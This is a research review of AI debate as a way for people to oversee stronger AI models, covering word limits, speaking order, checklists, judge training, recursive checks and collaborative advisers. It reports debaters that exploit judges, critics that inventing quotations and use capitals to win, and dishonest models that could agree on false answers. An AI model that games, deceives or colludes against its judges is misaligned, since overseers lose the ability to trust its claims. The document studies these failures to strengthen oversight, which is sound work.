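| Rule | Cue it removes | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the words in each speech | Length | Room to explain a subtle error |
| Release both speeches at the same time | How long each side took to write | The chance to answer a claim made in the same round |
| Judge each debate in both speaking orders | Any advantage from speaking first or second | Twice as much judging |
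| Allow only plain text | Bold type and capital letters | Emphasis on the sentence that matters most |

Word limits have the strongest support. Kenton and colleagues needed them to stop the critic from dominating, and enforced them with a penalty that grew with each extra word. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people less when it was restricted to shorter, slower replies, though brevity alone may not explain the difference.

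An equal word limit favors the side making false claims if a false claim takes fewer words to make than to refute. Limiting the number of claims would more directly keep debaters from making more than their opponents can answer, and would leave room to explain each one. But someone would have to decide what counts as a single claim, and debaters would have a reason to pack several into one sentence.

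Removing one cue can also lead a model to learn to use another. Under a 150-word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic began using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy did not fall. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capitals. Plain text would remove the capitals, and software that verifies quotations would expose the invented ones.

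Some format changes did not help. Without a critic, the team had the solver set out its work in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the steps and then fell quickly. When the team showed the judge two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

Equal time matters less in writing than in speech, but the time each side takes may still influence a judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest debaters often took longer, which would have helped the judge identify them. The researchers therefore withheld each pair of speeches until both debaters had finished. They were right to do so, because an AI that can invent a story in seconds would not reveal its dishonesty by taking longer.

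Speaking order needs a different remedy, because one speech has to come first on the page. Liu and colleagues found a large difference between speaking first and second, though the order was tied to the story. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech, which let the researchers present every debate in both orders.

Suppose a judge picks the honest side 70% of the time when that side speaks first and 50% when it speaks second. Choosing the order at random gives an accuracy of 60%, so the judge is as easy to mislead as before. But the order no longer favours the same side every time, so its effect cancels out over many debates. If two judges each see a different order, their disagreements also show which verdicts are doubtful. If they err independently, they will agree on half the debates, and the verdicts they agree on will be right 70% of the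 time.

### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist makes the judge look at particular things before deciding, so first impressions have less influence. Most of the evidence for this comes from law. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes experiments in which American judges worked through short problems and cases.

In one problem, a barrel falls on a passer-by at a warehouse. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. Out of a million barrels, about 900 will fall because of carelessness and about 9,990 despite proper care, so the chance that carelessness was to blame is only 8.3%. Most people conclude that it probably was. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose the highest, 76 to 100%. On a similar medical problem,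 fewer than 20% of doctors had been right.

Two other experiments suggest that structure might help. In the first, judges learned how an appeal had turned out, then said which of three outcomes they would have predicted. They tended to name the actual outcome. In the second, judges decided whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search a car. Some knew that the search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon, and others had to decide beforehand whether to allow it. Knowing the result made little difference. Of the judges who knew it, 28% found the grounds sufficient, compared with 24% of those who didn't.

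Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed legal rules on searches led judges to reason step by step. But the two tasks also differed in that one asked for a prediction and the other for a ruling, so the comparison supports structured judging only indirectly. Their proposals for courts include checklists, more time for decisions and more written reasons, but they describe the evidence on giving reasons as mixed. In one experiment they cite, having to explain an answer helped people estimate the length of the Amazon but made them worse at predicting which advertisement others would prefer. Judging a factual debate is probably more like estimating the river's length.

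Liu and colleagues propose that judges of AI debates assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner, as scoring rubrics in debate competitions require. They haven't tested this. They also report that structured methods have made court decisions more consistent between judges. Consistency would reduce random error, but judges can also be consistent because they all follow the same bad rule.

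Grading each argument may not be enough, since de Wynter and Yuan's annotators sometimes chose the debater with fewer points as the winner. A rubric could prevent this by requiring that the debater with more points win, but that would reward making many decent arguments, which AI systems do easily.

A more specific instruction, such as to consider the physical evidence first, might work better. Of the 369 people who judged Liu and colleagues' detective stories, 242 explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is a correlation. Physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier stories, and careful readers may have been more likely to mention it. Researchers could test the instruction by giving it to a random half of the judges.

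Even if that worked, the instruction to begin with physical evidence suits detective stories and might mislead someone judging a dispute about economics. Training could also weaken it, because if judges always begin with physical evidence, debaters will learn to present whatever physical evidence favours their side, however weak.

An easier precaution is to ask judges to restate the question before the first speech. In 17% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had misunderstood the question. Debaters who saw the restatement could correct such a misunderstanding, an opportunity the honest expert in Irving and Askell's trial did not have.

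### Training judges

In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with an overall average of 84%. If good judging can be taught, the weaker judges could improve a lot.

Some of the variation is luck. If the two judges with perfect records each judged about 18 debates, someone of average ability would have a 4% chance of a perfect record, so one such record among 19 judges wouldn't be surprising. The experiment also can't show where any real skill came from. Most of the participants were competitive debaters, but in Liu and colleagues' study, people with debating experience judged no better than others.

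Feedback may matter more than experience. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after every debate. They could also see a chart of the score they would get if they stopped at their current level of confidence and were right or wrong. Courtroom judges get very little feedback. Guthrie and colleagues point out that many cases settle before an appeal is decided, and that appeals can take years and may concern other issues. Long-serving judges did no better than newer ones on a short reasoning test.

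Anyone overseeing an advanced AI would be in a similar position, because nobody can tell them the right answer to a question that no person can check. A developer could mix in debates on questions with known answers, both to give judges feedback and to choose the best ones. The developer would need many of these debates, because a judge whose true accuracy is 60% has about a 13% chance of scoring at least 75% on a set of 20. With 100 debates, that chance falls well below 1%.

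How much training helps judges probably depends on whether practice can fix the mistakes they make. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges' most common error was overlooking a clear argument. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, the judge followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged. Michael and colleagues blamed superficial behaviour in 13% and rhetoric in 8%. These figures suggest that attention is a bigger problem than style, but there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, and the influence of style is hard to see in a transcript.

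Judges can also learn rules of thumb from practice that backfire. Without being told to, these judges began to rule heavily against any debater they caught in an obvious lie. This usually helps them reach the right verdict, but in 8% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had been caught saying something false.

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting, pooled verdicts and group discussion as open questions in its research agenda. Another is whether giving judges more time to reflect improves training overall, given that judges who take twice as long produce half as many verdicts. That could be a good trade if the extra time removes a systematic error, which more verdicts would not do, but a poor one if it removes only random mistakes.

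### Giving the judge a smaller question

Researchers can make the judge's task easier instead of improving the judge. In recursive debate, the debaters divide a hard problem into simpler ones, as in the prime-counting example. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) develops a version of this in theory, which UK AISI says still needs testing with people.

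Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks is safer than one large one, allowing for human mistakes. One of their examples is a conference timetable that an AI claims has no clashes. Suppose the timetable breaks one of its 20 requirements. A person who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the clash, and a 36% chance of still missing it after 20 random checks. If the person wrongly reports a clash in 2% of checks on a perfect timetable, that timetable has only a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. In a debate, an opponent who had read the timetable could point to the clash, so the judge would have only one thing to check.

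The mathematics assumes that somebody can divide the claim into parts that are easy to check, but this can go wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Ambiguous wording also makes a dispute hard to resolve, because a debater can change what a term means once the first meaning becomes awkward. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020. The organisers can save a copy of an AI debater from earlier in the debate, and the opponent can ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which answer will later be convenient. UK AISI notes that researchers have yet to reproduce the benefit in newer human experiments, partly because they can't save a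 copy of a person's state of mind.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two AI advisers who disagree work together instead of competing. The advisers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion once they agree, or after five rounds if they don't.

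The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions that the two advisers had answered differently, with only one adviser correct. The judges were all AI models, mainly GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both weaker than the advisers.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which advisers could change their answers | 62.1% |
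| *For comparison: always siding with the more accurate adviser* | 64.6% |

Discussion beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, but by 21.3 points with one pair of advisers and only 4.3 with the other. Debate beat discussion by about three points when the second pair advised stronger judges.

The judges seldom had a crux to check because the advisers reached agreement on about 98% of the questions. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method worked mostly by letting the advisers decide. When both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejected it. Trusting the adviser with the better record would have worked slightly better.

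Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honestly trying to find the answer, and acknowledge that a dishonest adviser could defeat the method. Two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a false answer, and neither would have any reason to warn the judge.
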